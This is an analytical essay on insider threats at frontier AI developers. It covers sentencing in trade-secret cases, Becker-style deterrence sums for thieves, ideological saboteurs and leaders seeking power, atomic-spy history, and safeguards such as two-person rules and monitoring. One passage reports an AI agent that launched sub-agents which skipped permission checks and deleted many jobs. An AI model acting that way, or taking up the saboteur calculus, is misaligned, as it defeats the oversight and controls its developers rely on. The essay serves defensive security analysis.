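| Linwei Ding (2026) | Google's AI computers | Seven counts of trade secret theft | One year minus a day |
| A former Apple engineer (2024) | Apple's self-driving car | Trade secret theft | Nearly four months |

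Liew is the exception, and he was not an insider. He ran a California company that obtained DuPont's secrets with help from former DuPont employees and won contracts worth more than $20 million from Chinese state-owned companies. His sentence also reflected several frauds and attempts to obstruct the case. Hao Zhang had worked for one of the American companies whose technology he stole. A judge convicted him of economic espionage too but gave him about a tenth of Liew's sentence, so the more serious charge evidently doesn't guarantee a long prison term.

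Gong, an engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files, some of them about technology that helps American fighter planes evade missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The military importance of the secrets may help explain why his sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, even though he pleaded guilty to only one count.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* states that Levandowski originally faced 33 counts and pleaded guilty to one. A judge ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette notes that the judge in a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company, had recommended the criminal investigation. Levandowski might not have been prosecuted without that lawsuit.

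An engineer who looked up the well-known cases would find that many convicted insiders spend less than two years in prison. These cases are too few to give a reliable average, and they leave out people whom companies dismissed quietly. The financial penalties look small compared with the wealth of AI staff. Ding's restitution would be about 2 per cent of the $10 million in equity that a typical Anthropic employee appears to own.

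### How certain and swift is punishment?

Nobody knows what share of insiders at AI developers get caught. Ding nearly escaped detection, even though Google is one of the richest companies in the world and had the records it needed to find his uploads. If he had not uploaded more files and appeared at a public conference, he might well have been in Beijing before anyone looked. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so prosecutors could have charged him but would have struggled to put him on trial.

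The FBI searched his home about eight days after Google found the earlier uploads, but it may not always be able to act that quickly. In October 2026, press accounts described many FBI counterintelligence squads as only 50 to 60 per cent staffed, which the bureau denied. A shortage would do the most damage in cases where the company has noticed nothing and agents have to find the spy themselves.

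The courts took much longer than the FBI.

| Stage of the Ding case | Date | Time since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Google finds the earlier uploads | 29 December 2023 | 19 months |
| First indictment | March 2024 | 21 months |
| Verdict | 29 January 2026 | 3 years and 8 months |
| Sentence | 1 September 2026 | 4 years and 3 months |

Other cases have taken even longer. Hao Zhang was arrested in May 2015 and sentenced more than five years later. Xiaolang Zhang, the former Apple engineer, was arrested in July 2018 and sentenced about five and a half years later to four months for stealing self-driving car intellectual property (Nilsson, 2024).

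These delays are long by the standards of AI research. If training methods kept improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance would have fallen about 45-fold between Ding's first upload and the verdict. A competent thief could have used the secrets, profited from them and moved on to newer methods before a jury heard the case.

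## Can punishment deter an insider who thinks the stakes are transformative?

The threat of prison deters only people who consider it before they act. Economists assume that a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. That model is reasonable for a thief who wants money, but it can fail for someone who thinks AI is about to save, destroy or take over the world.

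### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in a paper first published in 1968. According to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Criminals have the same basic motives as other people, but their potential gains and losses differ.

Let G be what an act adds to a person's best lawful alternative, p the chance of punishment, and F the cost of that punishment to them. Someone who is neutral about risk acts if

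G > p × F

If an insider would pay $2 million to avoid a penalty, a 10 per cent chance of that penalty has an expected cost of $200,000, so it is not worth risking for a gain of $100,000.

Becker defines the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so G can include revenge or the satisfaction of serving a cause. He defines the cost of prison as the earnings a person loses plus the value they put on their freedom, with later years counting for less. A highly paid AI researcher therefore loses more from a year in prison than most people do.

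### Certainty and severity

In this formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling F, but real offenders seem to respond more to p. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Much of the evidence comes from places where sentences suddenly became harsher. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. But the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

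A short jail sentence can deter people if it is nearly certain. In a randomised trial of people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

Becker knew that judges thought the certainty of punishment deterred more than its severity, and showed that his model could explain this only if offenders liked taking risks. Nagin's explanation is more convincing for AI staff: people who are arrested can lose their friends' respect and their place in society, whatever sentence follows. A researcher whose career depends on being trusted with secrets would lose most of that career on the day of the arrest.

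Long sentences also deter less than their length suggests because people discount the future. If someone counts each year as roughly 10 per cent less important than the one before, ten years in prison weigh about as much as 6.1 undiscounted years, and 20 years weigh about as much as 8.5, so doubling the sentence adds only about 39 per cent to its weight.

The chance of punishment is the product of several chances. Suppose a company has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a theft and an 80 per cent chance of then identifying the thief. Suppose also that prosecutors have a 70 per cent chance of getting that person into court and a 90 per cent chance of then winning a conviction. The chance of punishment is then about 25 per cent. If the company noticed 90 per cent of thefts, it would rise to about 45 per cent without any change in the law.

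Researchers know less about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. NSI (2024) ranks speed between certainty and severity, but Nagin notes that few studies have measured it and that the theory is unclear, since someone facing prison might sensibly prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

None of these studies tested engineers or spies, so they are only a rough guide to AI staff. Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes a finding by Nagin that people who have never offended rate their chances of being caught higher than experienced offenders do. Most AI staff would be first-time offenders, which should help deterrence. But people become less afraid each time they get away with something, and Linwei Ding's first uploads from Google went unnoticed for months.

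### Will the courts still matter?

An insider who expects AI to transform society may doubt that the punishment will ever arrive. Let q be the chance, in their opinion, that today's courts will still matter when judgment comes. The test then becomes

G > p × q × F

A slow legal system lowers q. Ding's sentence came about four years and three months after his first upload. If an insider sees a 20 per cent chance each year that AI will overturn the legal order, q is 0.8^4.25, or about 39 per cent. If the courts took only one year, q would be 80 per cent. Speed may therefore matter much more to this person than to an ordinary offender.

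A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that threatening to punish an AI system adds no further deterrence if the system already expects humans to switch it off. Someone certain that everyone will soon die would be in a similar position, but very few people are that certain. For someone who thinks there is an even chance of survival, the expected punishment is only halved.

The same doubts can also lower G. Money may be worth little if courts no longer protect property, so a thief who expects this has less reason to steal, unless they can spend the money first.

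### A thief, a believer and a leader

Suppose a buyer offers an employee $5 million for a company's secrets. If caught, the employee would lose shares, future earnings and several years of freedom, which they value at $20 million in total. The table shows the expected penalty, p × q × F.

| Chance of punishment if the courts still matter (p) | Courts certain to matter (q = 100%) | q = 80% | q = 40% |
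|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6 million | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 60% | $12 million | $9.6 million | $4.8 million |
| 90% | $18 million | $14.4 million | $7.2 million |

With a 30 per cent chance of punishment, the employee would refuse the bribe if they were sure the courts would still matter, but would accept it if they thought there was a 20 per cent chance that they wouldn't. Better detection can make up for this. If it raised the chance of punishment to 90 per cent, the employee would refuse even if they thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that the courts would still matter. Confiscating the bribe on conviction would also help, because it would lower the expected value of the $5 million. This calculation leaves out the employee's dislike of risk, which the one for well-paid staff included, but in both, penalties make a bribe less attractive.

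The second person believes that sabotaging a project would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. Suppose this person has 40 years left to live and counts a ten-year sentence as a quarter of a life lost. With p at 30 per cent and q at 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.0375 lives. The threat of prison would deter them only if they valued their own life more than 200 million times as highly as a stranger's. If execution were certain, they would still have to value it more than 8 million times as highly.

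Doubt about whether the sabotage would help makes much more difference. Suppose the believer thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 49 per cent chance that it would raise the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 8 million lives to 160,000, which still far outweighs the penalty. If the chance that it would help falls below 50 per cent, the believer has no reason to act even if nobody would punish them. In this calculation, a good argument that sabotage would backfire can change the decision, while the length of the prison sentence almost never does.

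The third person is a company leader who expects to control the courts. They think a plan to seize power has a 60 per cent chance of success, so q, the chance of failure, is 40 per cent. If the plan fails, they see an 80 per cent chance of punishment. Let V be the value they put on power and F be how much they fear ruin. The expected gain is 0.6V and the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.4 × F, or 0.32F, so they act if V is more than about 0.53F.

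If the chance of success were 10 per cent, the leader would have to value power at more than 7.2 times the penalty. Reducing the chance of success deters much more effectively than lengthening the sentence, since doubling the penalty would only double how much the leader must value power. AI-enabled coups are dangerous because the technology could raise the chance of success, and an overconfident leader might also misjudge that chance. A rich or well-connected person may also escape punishment without controlling the courts, as Anthony Levandowski's pardon showed.

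### Coercion and grievance

A coerced insider has to weigh one threat against another. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign service will imprison their brother for ten years if they refuse to help. Refusing would mean an expected five years in prison for the brother. Helping would bring a 30 per cent chance of ten years in prison for the employee, or an expected three years. An employee who cared as much about the brother as about themselves would help.

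Doubling the prison sentence would raise the employee's own expected loss to six years and might make them refuse. But once the employee has helped a foreign service, a longer sentence makes it harder to refuse the next request, because they have more to lose if the service exposes them.

People with a grievance may give little weight to the future. If an angry employee discounts it by 30 per cent a year, a penalty four years away counts for only about 35 per cent of its weight today, compared with 68 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Doubling a ten-year sentence would add only about 7 per cent to its weight for that employee. Some people act in anger without thinking about the consequences. The threat of being caught the same afternoon would probably deter them more than the maximum sentence.

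### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked on the first atomic bombs and gave secrets to the Soviet Union, mainly for ideological reasons.

Fuchs was a German communist who fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and offered its secrets to the Russians later that year, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. He thought the Soviets had a right to know. In his confession, excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *William Skardon*, he said he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight to the death. He took very little money, $280 in total according to Time's *Return of the Traitor*.

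Another extract, in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, shows that Fuchs at first meant only to tell the Russians that the project existed. They wanted details, and he eventually gave them the principle behind the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. After the war he began to have doubts and held some information back. He last passed on secrets in early 1949.

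The authorities came close to having no case against Fuchs. American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to him, but their programme, Venona, was too secret to reveal in court. MI5 read his mail and listened to his telephone calls from July 1949 but found nothing incriminating. An interrogator, William Skardon, won his confidence over several months, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. According to the National Archives catalogue, the conviction rested solely on this confession.

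History Today's *Atom Spy Klaus Fuchs Jailed* records that police arrested Fuchs on 2 February and a judge sentenced him on 1 March, after a trial of less than two hours. He received 14 years, the maximum, and served nine before moving to East Germany. Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, says that before the trial he asked his lawyer whether he would be executed. If so, he had confessed without knowing that he could not legally be sentenced to death.

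Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944. He later said he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. Gusterson (2023) adds that Hall was worried by reports that the general in charge had called the Soviet Union the bomb's real target. Later in 1944, Hall and a friend from Harvard, Saville Sax, contacted the Soviets in New York.

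Like Fuchs, Hall had expected to do very little. He said he had planned one brief meeting to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed, according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. According to the book for which he gave the statement, he also supplied a description of implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb. The Nuclear Museum reports that he continued to spy after the war, passing on information about work on the hydrogen bomb.

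Hall was never punished. The FBI questioned him in 1951, and the agent who interviewed him later said he was convinced of Hall's guilt but could not find enough evidence (Los Angeles Times, *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets*, 1999). Hall remembered walking out of the interview and waiting to be handcuffed. The government did not publish the decoded messages that named him until 1995 and 1996. He died in England in 1999. Near the end of his life he called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", but said he was not ashamed of him.

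Neither man seems to have weighed a long sentence against a large reward. Both took great risks for almost no money, which Becker's model allows if the gain includes service to a cause. But the chance of being caught was low in both cases, and Fuchs might also have gone free if he had not confessed. Their cases therefore don't show whether a high chance of being caught would have stopped them.

A judge sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death in 1951 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviets. EBSCO's *Rosenbergs Are Executed for Peacetime Espionage* describes how FBI agents waited at the prison on the day of the execution in June 1953 in case either of them decided to confess, but neither did. They may have been protecting their cause or their friends, and historians still dispute how far Ethel was involved, but for Julius at least, the death penalty did not outweigh whatever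 kept him silent.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fuchs and Hall expected the bomb to change the balance of power between countries, but there is no sign that they expected it to stop courts from trying them. For them q, the probability that courts would still be able to punish them, was close to one. Their cases suggest that belief can outweigh a real fear of punishment, but they are not evidence about a person who thinks the punishment will never come.

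They also wanted to spread a technology so that no country would have a monopoly on it. An employee who supports open models or fears one country's dominance might reason the same way about AI. Someone who fears extinction would probably have the opposite aim, since giving a model to a rival could speed up the race.

The Soviet Union was an ally when Fuchs and Hall began spying for it. It also needed factories, uranium and several years of work to turn their information into a bomb, which it first tested in 1949. But a thief with enough computers can run stolen model weights immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the thief would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

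Finally, a scientist who objected to the bomb had few lawful ways to act on that objection. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 for reasons of conscience but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why, whereas Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and explain his reasons to a huge audience. Becker's condition compares a crime with the best lawful alternative, and that alternative is now much better for a worried AI researcher than it was for Hall.

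### Why deterrence may still work

Very few people behave like the believer in the calculation. Many AI researchers think there is a serious chance of extinction, but those who have publicly acted on this belief have resigned, complained or changed jobs. Burkett describes one reason people with a strong cause hold back, which is that even in wartime it is easier to let others take the risks and hope to share in the victory. Preventing extinction would likewise benefit everyone, but only the saboteur would go to prison for it.

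Most people also have moral rules against theft and sabotage that they don't drop when a calculation produces a large number. They may distrust a calculation that turns a guess of 0.1 percentage points into 8 million lives.

Even a believer who cares only about the cause has reasons to fear being caught. Suppose a safety researcher expects lawful work over the rest of their career to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 4 million expected lives. A 30 per cent chance of losing that career is then an expected loss of 1.2 million lives. This would not outweigh the 8 million, but it is a far larger deterrent than the 0.0375 lives from counting only the believer's own years in prison.

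Exposure could also damage the cause itself. Developers might shut safety researchers out of important work, or politicians might treat every warning about AI as a cover for sabotage. Suppose undetected sabotage would save 8 million lives on average, but sabotage that the company detected would achieve nothing and cost 24 million lives by discrediting the movement. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected result is

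0.7 × 8 million − 0.3 × 24 million = −1.6 million

An insider who believes the stakes are transformative should hold back whenever the chance of detection is above 25 per cent, even if the sentence is short. This may be the best argument for using detection to deter such insiders, but it works only on people who accept that their act would discredit others. Someone who thinks the end is a year away may not worry about the movement's reputation.

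Accomplices are usually easier to deter than a committed leader, because they may hold the belief less strongly and have families or careers to protect. According to the Nuclear Museum, the direct evidence against the Rosenbergs came from Ethel's brother, David Greenglass, and his wife, Ruth. Greenglass had worked at Los Alamos and passed on secrets himself. John Seven reports for the History channel that Greenglass said he had implicated his sister in exchange for immunity for his wife.

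Each accomplice raises the probability that the leader will be punished, as each human helper would in a coup, so a plan that needs many people is much easier to deter than a lone employee copying a file.

Better detection can also stop an insider before the harm occurs. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes an earlier atomic case in which officials discovered a Soviet spy and removed him from classified work without arresting him. A believer who expects an attempt to fail has a reason to put the same effort into something lawful, and this reason does not depend on the courts or on q.

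### One undeterred person may be enough

Criminal law normally aims to reduce crime rather than eliminate it. Becker asks how many offences a society should permit, given that police, courts and prisons also cost money. That question makes sense for burglary, but an AI developer may not be able to tolerate even one theft of its most capable model. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

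Suppose 20 people at a company would seriously consider a harmful act at some point, and the threat of punishment has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of them. The chance that it stops all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one person acts is 64 per cent. If the threat worked 99 per cent of the time, that chance would still be 18 per cent. These figures assume that the 20 people decide independently, and nobody knows how many such people there are. Even so, a policy that deters nearly everyone could fail to protect the company.

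Insiders whom punishment does not deter may also be unusually dangerous. A thief who wants money has a reason to keep a stolen model valuable by selling it to only one buyer, while someone who wants to release it for the good of humanity would give it to everybody. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefit. Hall and Fuchs passed similar secrets independently, and Gusterson notes that Hall did not know about Fuchs, so at least one of them probably made less difference than he thought.

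Punishment is still worth keeping because it reduces the number of attempts, but a developer can't treat harsh penalties as proof that its staff are safe. Delaney and colleagues want developers' risk reports to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. Under that standard, a developer that relies on deterrence would need to explain why it would work on insiders motivated by ideology as well as those motivated by money.

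### How soon would the courts stop mattering?

The seriousness of the problem depends partly on whether anyone at a frontier developer would act to reduce the risk of extinction by a tiny amount, and whether they would be confident that a secret act would help. There is little evidence on either point, because people planning such an act do not report it in surveys. The value of q is also disputed, and depends on when transformative AI arrives and how it affects the legal system.

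Forecasters still disagree widely about the timing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt.

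An insider who stole something in December 2026 would be sentenced in about March 2031 if the case moved as slowly as Ding's. Patel forecasts that AI will have matched the best experts in every field by then, while Erdil's median estimate puts full automation about nine years later.

But the courts might survive the arrival of very capable AI. Suppose an insider sees an 80 per cent chance that such AI will arrive before the sentence, and a 25 per cent chance that the courts will then lose their force. There is then a 20 per cent chance that the punishment never comes, so q, the chance that it does, is 80 per cent. If the chance of early arrival is 30 per cent, q is about 93 per cent. Only an insider who expects both early arrival and the collapse of ordinary law has reason to largely ignore a future sentence.

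AI could also make punishment more likely. Investigators with better models might search years of access logs that nobody has had time to read and find a theft that the company missed. The FBI did not question Hall until more than six years after he first contacted the Soviets, but an engineer who copies a model today may have to worry about much faster investigators.

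## What can developers do about motives before anyone acts?

Prison sentences and lawsuits come after the harm. To prevent that harm, a developer has to reduce the number of staff who want to betray it and limit what any one of them could do alone. Engineers can restrict who copies a model, but managers, lawyers and counsellors have to deal with debts, threats and grievances.

### What developers say they can stop

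Anthropic gives the most explicit account. It applies protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 protects model weights against criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" because stopping them would take more security investment than the company had yet made.

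Anthropic uses "sophisticated" for anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. That includes an ordinary engineer with a grudge and the right permissions, but not a skilled spy in the sales department. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal a model. They still face obstacles, including a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, but Anthropic does not claim that these would stop them.

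Before 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. The company widened it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic kept the exclusion in its August 2026 risk report and added that no frontier developer could yet defend against such attackers, according to a security blogger's reading of the document, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that in April, people working for data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach and said they had not reached any weights. Their motive is not public.

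OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less specific. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". This states a goal without specifying which insiders OpenAI can already stop. The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework concerns models that might undermine human control, not employees. Google does tie its security recommendations to RAND's five levels, and RAND designed the third level to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

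Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold at which AI could replace all the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated progress. Beyond that threshold, the policy recommends that every frontier developer show that even malicious insiders with the most access would gain little power to cause a catastrophe. Restrictions on insiders should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation alone.

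In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic's reasoning implies that the industry now needs protection against malicious insiders of every rank. Three months earlier, it had said that no developer could stop sophisticated malicious insiders.

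### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have nearly identical wording. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a new model extensively inside the company, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Under SB 53, they must also explain how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

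Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer must keep the commitments in its framework, but it decides how much to commit to. It could apparently comply with a plan in which it admits that it cannot stop an engineer with access to the weights.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect against insider threats, a term the code extends to models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage. The code's measures include background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased weights. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. But the code binds only companies that sign it, and the AI Act, on which the code is based, does not state clearly whether it covers companies' internal use of models.

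These laws deal mainly with access and reporting. Apart from protecting some whistleblowers, they do little about the reasons an employee might have for causing harm.

### What a regulator could learn about motive

Delaney and colleagues would go further than the law. They want developers to explain how they flag employees whose behaviour causes concern, how they review each case and what happens next, in addition to providing the evidence on background checks, security violations and flagged staff. The reports would include violations in which nobody meant harm, and would give the number of people flagged only as far as employment and privacy law allows.

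This information would go to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the report on AI misbehaviour. An insider who knew what the vetters look for, or which activity the company does not record, could use that knowledge to avoid detection. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of security tests.

The number of people flagged is hard to interpret. A company that never looks would report zero, so a low number isn't necessarily reassuring. A rising number could mean that staff are becoming less trustworthy, or that they have begun to trust the reporting system. A regulator would need to know how many staff the company reviewed and how it found each case.

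### Measures for each motive

Treating staff fairly is supported by some of the best evidence. In a study published in 1990, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg followed three factories owned by one American manufacturer, two of which temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. At one, an executive explained the cut at length and expressed regret, while staff at the other got a short, unsympathetic announcement. Theft rose at both, but much more at the factory that got the short announcement. Staff at both had lost the same share of their pay, so the difference probably came from how the company treated them.

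Departures matter too, since dismissed employees commit a large share of sabotage. Allan Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues (2000) interviewed almost 1,000 people who had lost their jobs. About 17 per cent of those who felt the process had been very unfair sued for wrongful dismissal, compared with 1 per cent of those who thought it very fair. This is only indirect evidence about sabotage, because a lawsuit is a lawful response and people who sue may remember their treatment as worse than it was. But a truthful explanation and a decent final conversation take little effort, and the company can remove a person's access at the same moment without humiliating them.

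A developer could try to reduce financial motives by lending to staff who face a medical emergency or a tax bill on shares they cannot yet sell. If 1 per cent of 5,000 employees borrowed an average of $200,000, the loans would total $10 million, which is trivial beside the value of the company's weights. Nobody appears to have tested whether such loans prevent theft. The nearest evidence is Clara Xiaoling Chen and Tatiana Sandino's (2012) finding that American convenience stores that paid more than nearby competitors lost less stock to employee theft. Low-paid shop workers are very different from AI researchers, but the finding may apply better to the contractors who label data.

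Disclosure rules can cover outside jobs, large gifts, stakes in rival companies and bets on AI events. They work best on honest people, who may not have noticed a conflict of interest. Google prohibited conflicting outside work when Linwei Ding founded his start-up, and he didn't tell the company. Still, a hidden second job is much easier to prove than an intent to steal, so a rule gives the company a reason to act early.

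An employee who objects to the company on principle needs someone to take the objection seriously. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded the ways its staff can report breaches of its safety policy, and added a route for informal questions about possible breaches. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. These changes help someone who thinks the company has broken its own rules more than they help someone like Jacob Coxon, who thought the whole project was too dangerous.

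The US State Department has had a channel for that kind of disagreement since 1971. Diplomats can send a dissenting message to senior officials, who must reply, and the rules forbid retaliation. In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly, and the government fell the next month. But the channel has not stopped leaks. In 2017 a draft dissent against President Trump's travel ban reached the press while diplomats were still signing it.

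Evidence from companies is more encouraging. Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben (2020) studied internal reporting systems at American public companies and found that companies whose staff used the systems more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The systems may explain only part of the difference, because well-run companies may attract more reports. Still, the result suggests that many complaints are often a healthy sign.

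To protect people under foreign pressure, Delaney and colleagues want developers to say whether they train staff to recognise coercion and give those who think they are targets a confidential way to report it. Aviation has a useful precedent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licences for an accidental violation. They have sent in more than two million reports.

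NASA's reporting system for pilots works partly because NASA has no power to punish them. An AI company could likewise pay an outside lawyer or a non-profit to take an employee's first call. But NASA's system excludes crimes, and a frightened employee may already have committed one. Only prosecutors can promise leniency for that, so the company would need to bring in the authorities early.

Vetting complements all these measures, but it may not be the most urgent. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank priorities for AI security, and vetting was not in the top ten. A national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage ranked first.

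### Requiring a second person's approval

Under a two-person rule, nobody can reach the weights or change an important training run alone. An employee motivated by a bribe, a threat or a private conviction would need a second person to share the motive or fail to notice.

Suppose 200 people can request access to a model's weights, each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them (a deliberately high figure), and each willing person makes one attempt.

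| Rule | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 18% |
| A randomly chosen colleague must approve and always checks properly | 0.02% |
| A randomly chosen colleague must approve, but waves through 5% of requests | 1% |
| Insiders choose their own approver, and willing people always find each other | 1.7% |

The rule helps a great deal in every case, but the risk is about 50 times as high with careless approval as with perfect checking. Carelessness is likely because almost every request is innocent. Anthropic said in its February report that staff review of commands written by its AI coding agents was weak even against simple attempts at disguise, probably because reviewers so rarely found anything malicious that they had stopped being careful. A company could keep approvers alert by occasionally sending them test requests that they should refuse.

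The two-person rule works better against some motives than others. A grievance is usually personal, and a foreign service that threatens one employee would have to find and threaten another. Anyone who approaches a colleague also risks being reported to security. Beliefs spread more easily, especially among friends on the same team. Groups can share bad habits too. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers, who work under a two-person rule, had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating.

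Executives are the hardest insiders to check, because the people who approve their requests may depend on them for promotion. Requests from executives should go for approval to someone outside their chain of command, perhaps a security officer whom only the board can dismiss.

### What monitoring costs

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to be close to having "eyes on everything" in its AI development. It plans to keep central records of all critical activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

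There is a strong security case for close supervision. A single theft of weights may be impossible to reverse, and staff in banks and nuclear plants accept close supervision where the stakes are smaller. Records can also clear innocent people. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an open-ended task to an AI agent on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. If a colleague had suspected sabotage, the employee would have had trouble disproving it.

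Monitoring can reduce theft. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect employee theft. Identifiable theft fell by about 22 per cent, and sales rose.

But monitoring can also encourage misconduct. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues (2023), people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat than people who thought they were unobserved. The researchers attributed this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own behaviour. The effect was weaker among those who thought their employer treated them fairly. Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples of workers in a review and found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress and did not improve performance. The restaurant software looked for one specific offence, which may explain why it did better than general surveillance.

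Surveillance can also silence the people a company most needs to hear from. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had secretly monitored the laptops of five of its scientists. They had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices, and managers suspected them of leaking confidential information about the products. The agency had a legitimate secret to protect, but the software it used captured the scientists' messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists.

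An AI company's system that searches for unusual contacts or downloads might flag a safety researcher who is collecting evidence for a regulator. The anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires is of little use if an AI model reads everything staff write. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information, so its remaining staff have reason to wonder how the company would interpret such a flag.

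False alarms also do more harm when they concern people, because a mistaken alert about an employee could lead to a locked account, a rumour or a real grievance. A mistaken alert about a coding agent wastes a few minutes. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filtered and summarised, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts.

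European law offers a reasonable compromise between monitoring and privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or had good enough reasons for it. A developer could follow the same principles everywhere. It could record everyone's access to weights and training runs, and tell staff that it does. Reading a named person's messages would require a specific reason and approval from someone outside that person's management. Investigators would have no access to the safety reporting channel.

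Developers who monitor access records instead of private conversations would miss some warning signs. That is probably acceptable, since they can detect the harmful act itself from those records without learning about an employee's politics or fears.

### How could an outsider tell whether a programme works?

A year without a known betrayal is almost no evidence that a prevention programme works. If one in 100,000 staff betrays their employer each year, a company with 5,000 staff has a 95 per cent chance of having no betrayals in a given year. A programme that halved the rate would raise that chance to 97.5 per cent, and an outsider would have to wait decades to detect the difference.

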